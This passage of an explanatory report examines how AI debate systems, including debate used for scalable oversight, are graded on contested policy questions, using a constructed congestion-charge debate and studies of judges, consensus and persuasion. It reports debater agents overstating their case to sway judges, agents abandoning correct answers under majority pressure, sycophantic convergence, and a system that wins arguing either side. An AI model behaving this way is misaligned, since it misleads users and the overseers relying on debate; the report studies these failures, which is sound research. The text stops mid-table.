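# Evaluating AI debates on contested questions that have no known right answer

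## Debate systems and how they are usually graded

In an AI debate, two or more language models exchange arguments about a question over several rounds. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that learns from a great deal of text to produce more text. Researchers call each debater an agent. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) defines an agent as an autonomous system, built around an LLM, that can reason, plan, keep a memory and use tools. Many debate experiments use simpler agents, each consisting of a model and a written instruction that gives it a role or a position. The agents may all use copies of the same model.

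Researchers build two kinds of debate system. In debate for oversight, two agents defend opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between the answers. In multi-agent debate, several agents read one another's answers and revise their own until they reach a joint answer, often with no judge.

### Debate for oversight

The use of debate for oversight goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments of their outputs, and this breaks down once a task is too hard for a person to judge directly. To get around this problem, Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which two agents see a question and each state an answer. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game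 is zero-sum, so an agent can win only if the other loses.

Irving and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a question about where to go on vacation. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. The Alaska agent then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The Bali agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought of either point, and each agent raised one because it needed that point to win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they leave it to experiments to test whether that is true in a given setting.

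Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the few pixels the agents chose to reveal. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Later experiments replaced pixels with text and usually added a comparison called consultancy, in which a single agent argues for one answer and the judge may question the agent. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate as debaters became more skilled, but less accurate as consultants became more skilled. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) makes the same comparison with weaker LLMs as judges, and also measures how often they pick the right answer.

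Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the most recent large test with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns each of at most 100 words. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again after it. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% with consultancy. The gain from debate is statistically significant (p = .028), but it left the human judges only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Results for LLM judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85% to 90.40% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the fall could be noise (p = .068).

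### Multi-agent debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual form of multi-agent debate. Several copies of a model first answer a question independently. The system then gives each copy the others' answers and prompts it to use them in an updated response. It repeats this step for a fixed number of rounds.

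One of their examples is a word problem about a chest of gems. In the first round, one agent answers 225 and the other answers 595, which is correct. After reading the other solution, the first agent corrects part of its working and answers 560. In the next round, it also answers 595.

With three agents and two rounds, debate raised accuracy on arithmetic problems from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8%, and on grade-school mathematics from 77.0% to 85.0%. A majority vote among agents that never saw one another's work reached 69.0% and 81.0%, so the exchange itself seemed to improve accuracy on these tasks. Du and colleagues also noted that the agents were rather agreeable, and suspected that training on human feedback was the cause.

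Larger comparisons have been less favorable to debate. In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) tested several debate designs and several simpler methods on seven datasets of questions with known answers. Debate did not reliably beat the simpler methods, one of which asks the same model many times and takes the most frequent answer. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the best debate design scored 64%, the best method without debate 65%, and a single agent 60%. Those runs used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Some debate designs also improved a good deal once the experimenters adjusted how readily the agents agreed with one another, so the results are stronger evidence against common debate setups than against debate in general.

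In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs, which they called competitive and consensus-seeking debate. The task was to find errors in a model's output, and the dataset recorded which outputs contained errors. Competitive debaters misread the task requirements and overstated their case to win over the judge. Consensus-seeking agents dropped disagreements the judge could have used, and a strong agent sometimes gave up a correct judgment when paired with a weak one.

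### Accuracy

Nearly all of these results rest on a single formula. Suppose a system debates $N$ questions, $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer that comes out of debate $i$, and $y_i$ is the answer in the key. Then

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. In debate for oversight, $\hat{y}_i$ is the judge's verdict. In multi-agent debate it is the answer the agents settle on, or the majority answer if they still differ. A system that gets 82 of 100 arithmetic problems right has an accuracy of 0.82.

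Even when the right answers are known, a judge can achieve high accuracy without evaluating anything. If a model proposes 100 solutions, 80 of them correct, a judge that approves all of them without reading is 80% accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore scores judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". A label's F1 score combines the proportion of times the judge was right when using the label with the proportion of cases deserving the label that received it. The judge that approves everything gets 0.89 for "correct", 0 for "incorrect" and 0.44 overall. On programming and logic tasks, adding a critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models tested and made no difference in the other two.

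Macro-F1 fixes one weakness of accuracy but has the same main requirement, that someone supply $y_i$ without relying on the debate under evaluation. Researchers call such an independently accepted answer the ground truth.

### Rounds, stances and two kinds of measure

A *turn* is one contribution by one agent, a *round* is a stage in which every agent takes one turn, and the *transcript* is the written record of all turns. In a sequential debate, the second agent sees what the first has just written, while in a simultaneous debate each agent sees only earlier rounds. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous turns because earlier work had found that sequential turns can bias the judge towards the second speaker.

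An agent's *stance* is its stated position in a given round. On a multiple-choice question, the stance is the option the agent picks. For questions of opinion, *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), which shows how far an agent's stance moved as well as whether it moved.

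An *LLM judge* is a language model that labels or scores the text of a debate. It may pick the winner, as in debate for oversight, or rate a finished transcript for research. LLM judges are cheap and fast. Elasky and colleagues review earlier work which found that strong LLM judges match human preferences more than 80% of the time, but favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and text they generated themselves.

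An *outcome measure* scores how a debate ends, such as whether the final answer is accurate, whether the agents reached consensus, or which side the judge preferred. A *process measure* scores how the debate proceeds, without using an answer key. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used both kinds on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and one may do either. They used final accuracy to tell whether debate had helped, and process measures, such as whether agents changed their answers after a valid objection, to learn why. They found, among other things, that pressure from a majority kept agents from correcting errors independently. The researchers chose these puzzles because each has a verifiable solution, which let them check whether good conduct in the debate went with good results.

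A measure has *construct validity*, a term from psychology, if it captures the property it is named after. A bathroom scale gives nearly the same reading each time someone steps on it and measures weight well, but it is a poor measure of fitness. A person who gains muscle through training may see the number rise, and a person who loses weight through illness will see it fall. Similarly, a debate score labelled "engagement" or "agreement" may be exact and repeatable and still rise for reasons unrelated to either property.

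### Debates about policy

Researchers now also run debates on questions that, unlike those in the datasets above, have no settled answers. Pitre and colleagues describe growing use of such debates in policy, politics and city planning, where people want to explore trade-offs or anticipate how stakeholders will react. Their test debates include agents modelled on interviews with city-planning stakeholders, and agents that play political figures and answer questions about ideology. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), Wan, Wu and colleagues had agents discuss topics including universal basic income. The debates in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cover 50 open-ended questions from a collection of international opinion surveys.

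Some of the systems are meant for practical use. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool designed around needs that UN stakeholders had expressed to the United Nations University. A user enters a policy scenario, an LLM proposes which groups the policy would affect, and the system creates an agent for each group with its own background and values. The agents debate under formal rules; for example, an unanswered objection counts as conceded. A final component reports how each proposal fares under several systems of values. If the agents still disagree at the end, the tool includes the disagreement in its results. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the tool's output is no substitute for consulting the population.

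Several related systems are designed for city planning. *CoDesignAI* (2026) is a prototype in which agents help teams of public stakeholders in the early stages of urban design. It builds on earlier planning frameworks, including one in which some agents draw up a layout, others simulate the residents and others evaluate the result. The survey *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) classifies that framework as participatory planning.

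Yan, Dai and Nie (2025), in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, had agents stand in for communities in Chicago and Houston and vote on 27 transit policies. Each policy combined a bus fare, a sales tax and a fee for drivers, such as a congestion charge, at a low, medium or high level. This was a simulated referendum, not a debate, but it dealt with the kind of question now given to debate systems. The agents were more averse to taxes than the optimum of a conventional transport model would recommend. The gap alone cannot show whether the agents or the model had the better policy, and we would need to know that to score the agents' accuracy.

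### A constructed example: the congestion charge

The debate below is a constructed example. No language model produced it, and its facts don't come from a real city. It is small enough to check by hand, and all the process measures are applied to it.

The question is whether a city should introduce a congestion charge, a fee that drivers pay to enter the centre at busy times. Three agents, A, B and C, speak in that order for four rounds, making twelve turns in total, with no judge. Each agent sees everything written before its turn. After each turn, the agent states its stance, from −2 (strongly against the charge) to +2 (strongly for it).

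| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

A claim is a single assertion that another agent could accept or dispute. Round one contains eight claims, four of which are critical, meaning that leaving one out could change how a reader judges the question.

| Agent | Claim in round one | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| A | The charge would reduce peak traffic in the centre. | yes |
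| A | Emptier streets would make buses more punctual. | no |
| A | The revenue could pay for more frequent buses. | yes |
| B | The charge would take a larger share of income from low-paid drivers. | yes |
| B | The outer districts have no bus early enough for the first shift. | yes |
| B | Shops in the centre would lose customers who come by car. | no |
| C | The effect on traffic depends on how high the charge is. | no |
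| C | The cameras that enforce the charge cost money to run. | no |

The whole debate contains 12 distinct claims, mentioned 24 times in total. Eight of the claims are in the table, and the other four first appear in later rounds.

In its opening turn, B says, "A cleaner who starts at five in the morning has no bus to take, and she would pay this charge out of a small wage." In round two, A returns to the revenue and the buses it could fund. B softens its score to −1 and says, "If the money really goes to buses, the charge is easier to defend, but the early shift still has no way to get to work." C stays at 0 and asks, "Would the new buses run before the charge begins, or only once the money has come in?"

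In round three, A offers a compromise, saying, "A moderate charge, with a review after one year, would be a balanced way forward." B answers, "I agree that a moderate charge with a review is reasonable," and moves from −1 to +1. C calls the proposal fair and also moves to +1. In round four, the agents write their joint position, which begins, "We support a moderate congestion charge, with a review after one year."

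## Why accuracy cannot grade a debate on a contested question

The congestion-charge debate ends by recommending a moderate charge with a review, but there is no answer key to compare that with. A grader who wrote one would be choosing the score, because the same twelve turns would score 1 if the key were "introduce the charge" and 0 if it were "do not introduce the charge".

### The argument

The argument against grading by accuracy has two premises: accuracy requires an answer that people accept independently of the debate, and a contested question has no such answer in time to grade the debate. If both are true, accuracy cannot be calculated for contested questions, because $y_i$, one of the two inputs to its formula, is missing.

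Accuracy requires an independent answer key. If a grader took the key from the debate itself, for example by treating the judge's verdict as the right answer, $\hat{y}_i$ would always equal $y_i$, and every debate would have an accuracy of 1, however badly the agents argued. Taking the key from a second debate system would avoid this, but the score would measure how often the two systems agree. They could agree on a wrong answer, especially if they run on the same model.

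The premise that contested questions have no answer to put in the key is more open to dispute. With the congestion charge, people disagree about what would make an answer right. A and B could read the same surveys and still differ over how much hardship for early-shift workers is acceptable in return for faster buses. This is different from a question whose answer is merely hard to find, such as how many fish are in a lake. People agree on what it would mean to count the fish, and a better survey would bring the estimates closer to the truth.

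Accuracy is a score computed from an accepted answer key. In this sense, it is undefined for the question of whether the city should introduce the charge, because that question has no accepted key. Some philosophers hold that moral questions have right answers whether or not anyone accepts them. Even if they are correct, no grader can use those answers, because people who believe in moral facts disagree about what the facts are. For a purely factual question that nobody has answered yet, accuracy is defined, but nobody can compute it until the answer is known. Most policy questions contain parts of both kinds, so it helps to separate them.

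### Four sources of contest

People may disagree about a policy because facts are missing, they hold different values, they use a word in different senses, or the answer depends on a forecast that can't be checked until after the decision. All four reasons apply to the congestion charge.

| Part of the question | Source of contest | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the outer districts have a bus early enough for the first shift? | none | the bus timetable |
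| What share of their income would low-paid drivers pay? | unresolved fact | a survey of incomes and car journeys |
| Would peak traffic fall, and would shops lose customers? | late forecast | traffic counts and sales figures from later years |
| Would the city spend the revenue on buses? | late forecast | the budgets of later years |
| Would the charge be fair? | disputed concept | a shared meaning of "fair" |
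| How much hardship for early-shift workers is acceptable in return for faster travel? | conflicting values | no amount of evidence |

One of the critical claims, B's point about the early bus, is not contested, and anyone with a timetable can check it. C's claim in round three that A's proposal is fair is harder to check, because C doesn't explain what "fair" means. A flat charge is fair if fairness means that everyone pays the same price for the same road space, and unfair if it means that everyone gives up a similar share of income. C and B could agree on every number and still mean different things by "fair".

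*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) divides such questions more finely. Its benchmark of questions without a consensus has seven categories. The known unknowns, such as "Are there parallel universes?", belong with the unresolved facts. The moral dilemmas, matters of taste and cultural norms depend mostly on values. The cases of causal ambiguity involve a disputed concept. In one, a father stops to help an injured person and is late to collect his son from school. A neighbour drives the boy home, and a drunk driver hits the neighbour's car, injuring the boy. Readers can agree on all these events and still disagree about whether the father caused the injury. No category is specifically for forecasts, although much of the disagreement over a policy is about what the policy would do.

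### Looking for a key anyway

A grader could score only the parts of the question that have answers. In the congestion-charge debate, the grader would check B's claim against the timetable and mark it true or false. The check is worth making, because a debate full of false statements is a bad debate whatever the question. But the score would measure the accuracy of the claims, not of the conclusion. All eight claims from round one could be true, and A could cite them in favour of the charge while B cited them against it, both with perfect factual accuracy. An agent could also protect its score by making only safe claims. If B had ignored the early-shift workers and only pointed out that cameras cost money to run, its score would be just as high, but the debate would be less useful.

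A and B could still disagree about the charge after their forecasts had resolved. Suppose the city introduces it and, a year later, peak traffic has fallen by 15%, the buses run on time, and 2,000 early-shift workers pay the charge because they still have no bus. A would call this a success, and B would call it the harm that B had predicted, because they weigh hardship against speed differently. The city also could not observe what would have happened without the charge. Traffic might have fallen anyway, for example because fuel became more expensive. Officials need to know how far to trust the debate before they decide, so the outcome would come too late to help them.

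Agreement among experts is a better candidate for the answer key, and researchers routinely use it to label factual claims. But it fails on a contested question almost by definition, because informed people disagree. If a grader used the majority view among experts as the key, accuracy would measure conformity with the majority. Radharapu and colleagues make a similar objection to existing benchmarks for LLM judges, which compare the judge with the majority of human raters and overlook minority views. Expertise is also specific to a subject, so a transport engineer, for example, has no special authority on how to weigh a cleaner's wages against other people's travel time.

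For some of their questions, Radharapu and colleagues use the whole distribution of human answers instead. Where human answers were available, they generally kept only questions on which the most popular answer had at most 70% of the votes. An LLM judge that always picks the most popular answer would match every majority label on these questions but misrepresent the people it stands in for. They measured this mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. LLM judges that answered more consistently were further from the human distribution. The divergence is a reasonable way to check whether a model reflects the range of opinion in a population, but a poor way to grade a debate, because a good argument may rightly move people away from the opinions they started with.

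### Controversial claims with known answers

Another option is to test debate systems on claims that many people dispute but that evidence has settled. A system that does well on those may also do well on contested questions with no known right answer.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The 68 human judges were chosen from 650 candidates. Half of the judges held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against a claim for three rounds, and the judge could question either one. In consultancy, a single consultant argued one side, which was correct half the time. Both formats had 448 sessions,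 and judges gave a verdict before and after each session.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Gap in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate raised mainstream judges' accuracy by 6.9 points. The 15.2-point improvement described in the abstract is the final accuracy gap between debate and consultancy, and about half of it arose because consultancy made these judges less accurate. The 4.7-point gap among sceptical judges is not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

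These figures come from the June 2025 version of the paper, in which only LLM judges assessed claims about climate change. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings version, Rahman and colleagues report that human judges also assessed climate claims, and that debate had a 4 to 10% advantage over consultancy across the two topics. The 10% matches the earlier COVID-19 result, so the 4% presumably comes from the climate claims.

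LLM judges did well in this study, reaching 78.5% accuracy with personas modelled on the human participants and 69.8% without them. Carro and colleagues found mixed results for LLM judges, so the benefit of debate seems to depend a good deal on who is judging, even when the questions have known answers.

Some of this should carry over to contested questions. A debate about a congestion charge contains factual claims, and the COVID-19 results give some reason to expect that people with strong opinions will judge those claims better after hearing two opposing sides than one adviser. The results may not extend to the rest of the question, partly because Rahman and colleagues kept claims that people could verify with reliable sources and dropped those whose truth was likely to change with time. These criteria are sensible for an experiment that needs an answer key, but they exclude most of what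 makes a policy question contested.

In a debate on a settled claim, one debater defends a falsehood that the other can try to expose, but A and B may both be telling the truth about the congestion charge. If B persuades a listener that low-paid drivers would suffer, B has not exposed a lie, because A never denied that they would.

The study's finer measures also depend on the answer key. Mainstream judges switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions, which Rahman and colleagues call harmful changes. They also report that judges' confidence was better calibrated after debate than after consultancy, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335. The Brier score averages the squared difference between a judge's confidence and whether the judge was right, so lower is better. If a resident comes to support the congestion charge after listening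 to a debate, nobody can classify the change as harmful or beneficial, or the resident's confidence as excessive, without first deciding whether the city should have the charge.

### Consensus and majority vote

Without an answer key, researchers can still score how a debate ends. Consensus is the simplest measure because it requires only the agents' final stances. In the congestion-charge debate, all three agents reach +1 in round three. A consensus score would count this as a complete success, even though the agreement may be mere sycophancy. In round two, B said that early-shift workers still had no way to get to work, and A's compromise does not provide one.

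Carro and colleagues found that panels of LLM judges became less accurate when the judges had to agree on an answer. They formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed each copy to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. After reading a debate, the judges discussed it until they reached a joint answer. This lowered the panels' accuracy from 48.96% to 44.04% (p = .022). Most of the loss came from panels in which the majority held the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.55% to 81.91%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority.

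In panels of seven copies of the same model, which did not have to agree, judges in the minority abandoned correct answers 16.5% of the time and incorrect ones 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, where they abandoned correct answers 11.1% of the time and incorrect ones 27.8% of the time. A consensus score would be the same whether the minority had abandoned a correct answer or an incorrect one.

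A majority vote avoids the pressure to agree, because each agent or judge can vote independently. In human experiments by Carro and colleagues, the accuracy of groups that voted rose from 43.06% before the debate to 62.50% after it. Voting can improve accuracy when each person has some independent chance of finding the right answer, because individual mistakes then partly cancel out. There is no comparable reason to expect votes on how much hardship is acceptable to converge on anything except the most common preference.

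The composition of the group can also decide the vote. The 48.96% above is the accuracy of the three-judge panels' majority votes before any discussion. Panels in which most judges held the true belief scored 92.55%, which implies that the others scored about 5%. The two kinds of panel read the same debates and differed in the belief of just one judge. In the congestion-charge example, replacing C with a second agent like B would make the opening vote two to one against the charge, even though nobody had offered a new argument.

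A city council may still have good democratic reasons to follow a majority vote. But those reasons concern who is entitled to decide, and they apply whether the debate was careful or careless.

### The judge's verdict

An alternative to counting votes is to have a judge read the whole exchange and pick a winner. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* directly tests how LLM judges behave on questions without a consensus. Radharapu and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, the same questions in different roles. Each model answered the questions directly and also judged written answers for the two sides. For the debates, two copies of the model argued for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie. The researchers measured neutrality as the share of neutral answers or ties. They offered the neutral option explicitly because GPT-4o had seldom chosen it unprompted.

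Models were generally most neutral when they answered directly. When they compared two answers side by side, neutrality fell for all models and datasets. It also fell for nearly all models after a debate about controversial questions, matters of taste, known unknowns, moral dilemmas or causal ambiguity. The main exceptions were Llama models, which became more neutral on some questions about ambiguous language and social norms.

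The judges often relied on their own rules. They tended to answer "no" to scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections. On political questions, such as citizenship for the children of undocumented immigrants, they relied on constitutional precedent. People could reasonably disagree about either rule, and a debate that happens to suit the judge's rule can win without being better.

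Radharapu and colleagues then varied the debating and judging models, and found that the share of ties depended on the judge and changed little with the debaters. They conclude that judges keep their initial stance regardless of the arguments. The result does not quite establish this, because two sets of debates could have the same share of ties but different winners. It does show that a judge picking a winner is weak evidence that the arguments were decisive, since some judges readily pick winners whoever is debating. The study used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

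Carro and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a judge's starting beliefs matter. Before debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was 91.41% accurate when its instructions contained a true general belief about the topic and 13.13% accurate when they contained a false one. After it read the same debates in both conditions, its accuracy was 93.43% and 8.08%, respectively, so the debates slightly widened the gap.

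Neutrality is a poor substitute for accuracy on contested questions, because a judge can call a tie without weighing the arguments. When judges scored the two answers separately, they often gave equal scores because both were well written. Radharapu and colleagues accept that neutrality is not always appropriate, since developers may want a model to take a stand on some disputed matters. They add that people may disagree about which questions belong in the benchmark, and give the example of whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures.

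### Winning and persuading

A verdict is a natural measure when the aim is to win. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, a system built to compete in American policy debate, a school and college activity in which one team proposes a plan and the other attacks it. Groups of agents search more than three million pieces of evidence from past tournaments and write a full debate of eight speeches.

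Five experienced coaches rated three arguments by the system and three by human debaters, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5, the system averaged 4.32 for quality and the humans 3.65. The system also scored higher for factuality (4.45 to 3.98) and for summarising the evidence faithfully (4.81 to 4.05). These separate ratings are more informative than a single verdict, but they cover only six arguments.

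Roush and colleagues also ran 20 simulated rounds against human-written cases. The LLM Gemini judged the rounds and declared DeepDebater the winner in 17. To check whether the result depended on the judge, Roush and colleagues gave the same transcripts to two other models. DeepDebater's win rate was 80% with Claude as judge and 83% with GPT-4.1. One verdict on each of 20 rounds cannot produce 83%, so that figure either averages several runs or contains an error. The agreement suggests that the result is not specific to Gemini, but all three judges may share a preference for the dense evidence and point-by-point replies that Gemini often praised.

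DeepDebater won eight of its ten rounds in favour of a plan and nine of its ten rounds against one. This is an excellent record for a competitor, but it is a warning to a city that wants to know what to do about congestion. A system that can win on either side would produce equally favourable verdicts for and against a congestion charge, depending on which side it was assigned.

Audience persuasion, the share of listeners who move towards a speaker's position, has the same weakness. The consultancy sessions run by Rahman and colleagues illustrate this because they used questions with an answer key, which can separate good persuasion from bad. Judges who began with the wrong answer switched in 74.7% of sessions when the consultant argued for the right one, but judges who began with the right answer also switched in 50.7% of sessions when the consultant argued for the wrong one. A persuasion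 score would have counted both kinds of switch as successes. On the congestion charge, there would be no answer key to identify the switches to a wrong answer and exclude them.

### Debate where no answer is final

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) argue that debate's real value lies in defeasible domains, because these have no final answer. A domain is defeasible if better reasoning could in principle defeat any position in it. They note that debate often fails to beat simpler methods on questions with known answers.

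This claim is plausible. A user with an arithmetic problem needs only the answer, while someone deciding on a congestion charge may benefit from hearing the objections, whatever the agents conclude. But the claim needs separate support, because the fact that debate adds little on questions whose answers researchers can check is not evidence that it adds more on contested ones.

Giovannelli and Kent propose CHAL, the Council of Hierarchical Agentic Language. Each agent keeps a structured record of its thesis and the claims, evidence and assumptions behind it, and rates the strength of most components from 0 to 1. The agents challenge one another's records and respond, and an LLM adjudicator decides each exchange. An agent that loses an exchange must weaken the relevant part of its record.

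The adjudicator gives the challenger and the defender separate scores for logic and ethics, according to a system of logic and a system of ethics that the user selects. It then combines the scores. For the challenger, the total is

$$\sigma^c = w_L\,\sigma^c_L + w_E\,\sigma^c_E, \qquad w_L + w_E = 1$$

where $\sigma^c_L$ and $\sigma^c_E$ are the scores for logic and ethics, and $w_L$ and $w_E$ are their weights. The defender's total, $\sigma^d$, has the same form. A side wins the exchange if its total exceeds the other's by at least a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise the exchange is unresolved.

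Suppose A challenges B's opposition to the congestion charge. The adjudicator gives A 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, and B 0.5 for logic and 0.7 for ethics, with a threshold of 0.1. A wins by 0.8 to 0.5 if only logic counts, while B wins by 0.7 to 0.4 if only ethics counts. With equal weights, both score 0.6 and the exchange is unresolved. The user can therefore get any of the three verdicts on the same exchange by changing the weights.

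Because no existing benchmark covers this kind of debate, Giovannelli and Kent evaluated CHAL by ablation, which means changing or removing one part of a system to see what difference it makes. An empiricist agent and a supernaturalist agent debated whether free will exists, in ten runs of five rounds for each adjudicator setting. All the agents used OpenAI's o4-mini. The empiricist did better when only logic counted and when both logic and ethics counted. The supernaturalist did better when only ethics counted, although it presented similar arguments.

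An ablation like this can show that the adjudicator's values affect the result. This is a reason for caution about verdicts in general, because an ordinary LLM judge also has values, and nobody has written them down. The ablation cannot determine which setting produced the better debate. To rank the settings, Giovannelli and Kent would need a standard that does not depend on the choice between logic and ethics.

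The same difficulty affects their second ablation, which added a third agent with a different philosophical outlook. The final beliefs of all the agents then varied less from run to run, which Giovannelli and Kent interpret as refinement. They could be right if the extra challenges removed weak claims, but the third agent could also have steered every run towards the same mistake. The spread of the results would look the same in either case.

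CHAL also scores each agent's position as a whole. This score, the thesis strength, is the average strength of the agent's claims multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of claims. With the default setting and $n$ claims of average strength $\bar{s}$,

$$s_\theta = \bar{s}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The factor prevents an agent from getting a high score with a single claim, but it also lets an agent raise its score by adding claims. If B holds its two claims about low-paid drivers and early buses at a strength of 0.8 each, its thesis strength is 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.53. If B adds its claim about lost customers at 0.6, the average strength of its claims falls to 0.73, but its thesis strength rises to 0.55. Other agents can attack the new claim, and the adjudicator may then force B to weaken it. If that doesn't happen, B's case against the charge scores higher even though its claims are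 weaker on average.

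## What counts as a good process when no answer is known to be right

A grader with no answer key for the conclusion of the congestion-charge debate can still score the twelve turns that led to it, but needs a reason to care about those turns. Political philosophers have offered two reasons, mostly while arguing about parliaments, juries and elections.

On the instrumental view, a good process matters because it tends to produce better answers. On the procedural view, people should give reasons, hear one another fairly and respond to objections whatever answer they reach. Both views often recommend the same conduct, but people who grade debates need different evidence depending on which view they hold. If they grade for instrumental reasons, they have to show that high-scoring debates reach better conclusions more often, which requires questions with known answers. Those who grade for procedural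 reasons have to argue that the conduct matters in itself and show that the score measures it.

### Fair treatment and better answers

The procedural view owes much to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In his discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences, including the bad ones. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) draws six rules for discussion from Habermas and related theorists. Everyone may take part and raise any point. Speakers justify their claims, consider the common good, respect one another, aim for agreement based on reasons, and mean what they say.

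The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson emphasise reciprocity. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) explain in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* that reciprocity requires citizens to offer reasons that people who disagree with them can accept, and to connect their own interests to more general moral principles. A driver who opposes the congestion charge only because it would cost him money does not meet this standard. B comes closer by pointing to low-paid workers who have no other way to travel.

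The main objection to the procedural view is that a coin flip is also fair. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, imagines a society that replaces its votes with random selection. Nobody could change the result, so everyone would have equal influence over it, and the society would save the cost of elections. Hardly anyone would accept this, so Estlund concludes that people want more from democracy than fairness. He suggests they want a procedure to take account of citizens' views because they expect those views to produce better decisions than a coin flip would.

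A defender of the procedural view can reply that a coin flip gives nobody a reason. The cleaner in B's example would have to pay the charge without hearing why having no bus to take did not count against charging her. Habermas, Gutmann and Thompson require such an explanation as well as equal influence, so the coin-flip objection works better against equal influence alone than against their standard. They would still have to say why exchanging reasons matters so much if it never improves a decision.

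Estlund's position, epistemic proceduralism, combines the two views. He holds that a democratic law can bind people even when it is mistaken, because of the procedure that produced it. The procedure has this force partly because it does better than chance at finding good decisions. His model is the jury trial. A jailer should not release a prisoner just because he thinks the jury got it wrong. But if evidence and cross-examination did nothing to separate the guilty from the innocent, it would be hard to see why the jailer should respect the verdict.

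Estlund raises two obvious objections to the instrumental part of this position in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. The first is that political questions may have no correct answers, and the second is that ordinary people may be bad at finding them if they do. In *Democratic Authority*, he replies to the first that he needs only a very thin notion of truth. Anyone who thinks gender discrimination is unjust already accepts that the statement "gender discrimination is unjust" is true. He replies to the second that the procedure can be far from infallible, provided that it does better than a random choice and that there are no grounds for rejecting it from any reasonable point of view.

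Counting votes alone would not always give a procedure this advantage. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 quantifies how independent mistakes cancel out in a majority vote between two options. If each voter has a 51% chance of picking the better option, a majority of 1,000 voters will pick it about 73% of the time, and a majority of 10,000 about 98% of the time. Estlund does not rely on the theorem, partly because political choices often involve more than two options.

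### The Discourse Quality Index

Steenbergen and colleagues turned most of the six rules into the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), a set of codes that researchers assign to speeches. They left out sincerity because a coder cannot observe what a speaker really wants. Coders use seven categories and score a speech only if it contains a demand, a proposal about what the group should or should not do.

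| Category | Codes |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption hinders the speaker; 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason with no clear link to the demand, or only illustrations; 2: one complete justification; 3: two or more |
| Content of justification | 0: the interests of particular groups; 1: neutral; 2a: the greatest good for the greatest number; 2b: help for the least advantaged |
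| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: only negative statements; 1: nothing explicit; 2: at least one positive statement |
| Respect for others' demands | the same codes as for groups |
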